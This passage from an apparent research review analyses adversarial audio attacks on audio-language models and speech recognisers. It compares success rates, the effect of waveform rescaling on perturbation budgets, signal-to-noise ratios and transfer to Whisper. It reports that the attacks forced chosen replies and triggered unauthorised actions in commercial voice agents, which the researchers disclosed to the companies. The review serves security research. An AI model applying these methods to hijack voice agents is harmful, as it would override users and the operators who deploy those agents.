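Chen and colleagues shaped their perturbations like echoes and set no max-norm budget, so their attack doesn't belong in the tables above. They tested 13 models, of which three used discrete tokens, nine used continuous vectors and one used both. Each recording had to produce a chosen reply regardless of what the user asked, and they tested it with 100 requests they had not used in the search. For 12 of the models, the average success rate was above 90% for each type of design.

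The exception was SpeechGPT, a discrete-token model, with 23% to 57%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its vocabulary of only 1,000 audio tokens, compared with more than 16,000 in the other two discrete-token models. A small vocabulary has large gaps between tokens, so a small perturbation is less likely to change any of them. This is plausible, but the three models also differ in other ways. The attack's good results on the other two suggest that discrete tokens alone give little protection once the attacker has a usable approximation to the gradient.

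### When the software rescales the sound

*SoundBreak* clips the perturbation to ε, adds it to the recording, then divides the whole waveform by its largest absolute value so that it peaks at 1. The division also rescales the perturbation, so the model receives it at a different size.

If a recording has a peak of P and the perturbation adds its full ε at the peak sample, the new peak is P + ε. After division by this new peak, the largest change from the perturbation is ε/(P + ε).

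| Budget before rescaling | Largest change for a loud recording (P = 1) | Largest change for a quiet recording (P = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Rescaling makes a budget of 0.01 about nine times as large for a quiet recording and halves a budget of 1 for a loud one. Raising the budget from 0.3 to 1 therefore changes much less than one would expect from the figures, particularly in quiet recordings. In one set of tests on VideoLLaMA2, the success rate was 49% at 0.3, 52% at 0.7 and 74% at 1.

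Rescaling changes the speech and the noise by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the signal-to-noise ratio, which makes that ratio more informative than ε. *SoundBreak* reports ratios between −11.5 and 0.6 dB for its seven losses. At 0 dB the noise has as much energy as the original sound, and at −11.5 dB it has 14 times as much. A listener would probably notice noise that strong, although the paper describes several of these attacks as having low perceptual distortion, based partly on a measure designed for comparing images, which it applied to spectrograms.

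### Whisper and transfer between models

Results on whether perturbations transfer to Whisper look contradictory. Xie and colleagues tested perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 on a small version of Whisper. Its word error rate was 4% without an attack, and the perturbations changed it by no more than about 1.5 percentage points. *SoundBreak* tested perturbations made for VideoLLaMA2 on a large version of Whisper, and with two of the paper's seven loss functions, the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time.

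The loudness of the noise accounts for much of the gap. The two successful perturbations in *SoundBreak* had roughly 150 and 1,400 times as much energy, relative to the speech, as those of Xie and colleagues. *SoundBreak* concludes that Whisper responds mainly to the amount of distortion, but its figures only partly support this.

| Loss used to make the noise | Signal-to-noise ratio | Rise in Whisper's word error rate |
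|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the correct answer | −11.5 dB | 97 points |
| All losses combined | −6.2 dB | 49 points |
| Distance between encoder vectors | −1.8 dB | 96 points |
| Attention to the video | −1.0 dB | 10 points |

Noise optimized with the encoder loss did nearly twice as much damage as noise optimized with the combined loss, even though it was much weaker, so the damage depends on the structure of the noise as well as its energy.

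Neither study shows that Whisper resists attacks computed from its own gradients. Qwen2-Audio's encoder is a version of Whisper's, and the attack by Ziv and colleagues worked through that encoder with a limit of 0.02.

Transfer works better between similar models. When Xie and colleagues tried their wav2vec 2.0 perturbations on HuBERT, another recogniser first trained on untranscribed speech, the word error rate rose from 2% to between 9% and 19%. Perturbations made on HuBERT gave wav2vec 2.0 an error rate of 4% to 12%. Both models take the raw waveform as input and use the CTC loss, whereas Whisper takes a spectrogram and generates its transcript one token at a time. Xie and colleagues suggest that these differences protect Whisper, but they didn't test them separately.

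Perturbations have transferred poorly between audio-language models. The output-lengthening perturbations of Cheng and colleagues succeeded on a different model only 7% to 13% of the time. In *SoundBreak*, the rate was below 5% for every pair of models, but this is weak evidence of poor transfer because the test used a loss whose perturbations succeeded at most 10% of the time even on the model they were optimised for.

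If a company publishes a model closely related to its commercial product, an attacker may not need adversarial audio that transfers between unrelated models. Chen and colleagues made adversarial audio on their own computers and used it to trigger unauthorised actions in voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft, both of which have openly released related models. They reported the weaknesses to the companies. Ziv and colleagues argue that products built on the same public encoder could share a weakness, but they tested only Qwen2-Audio.
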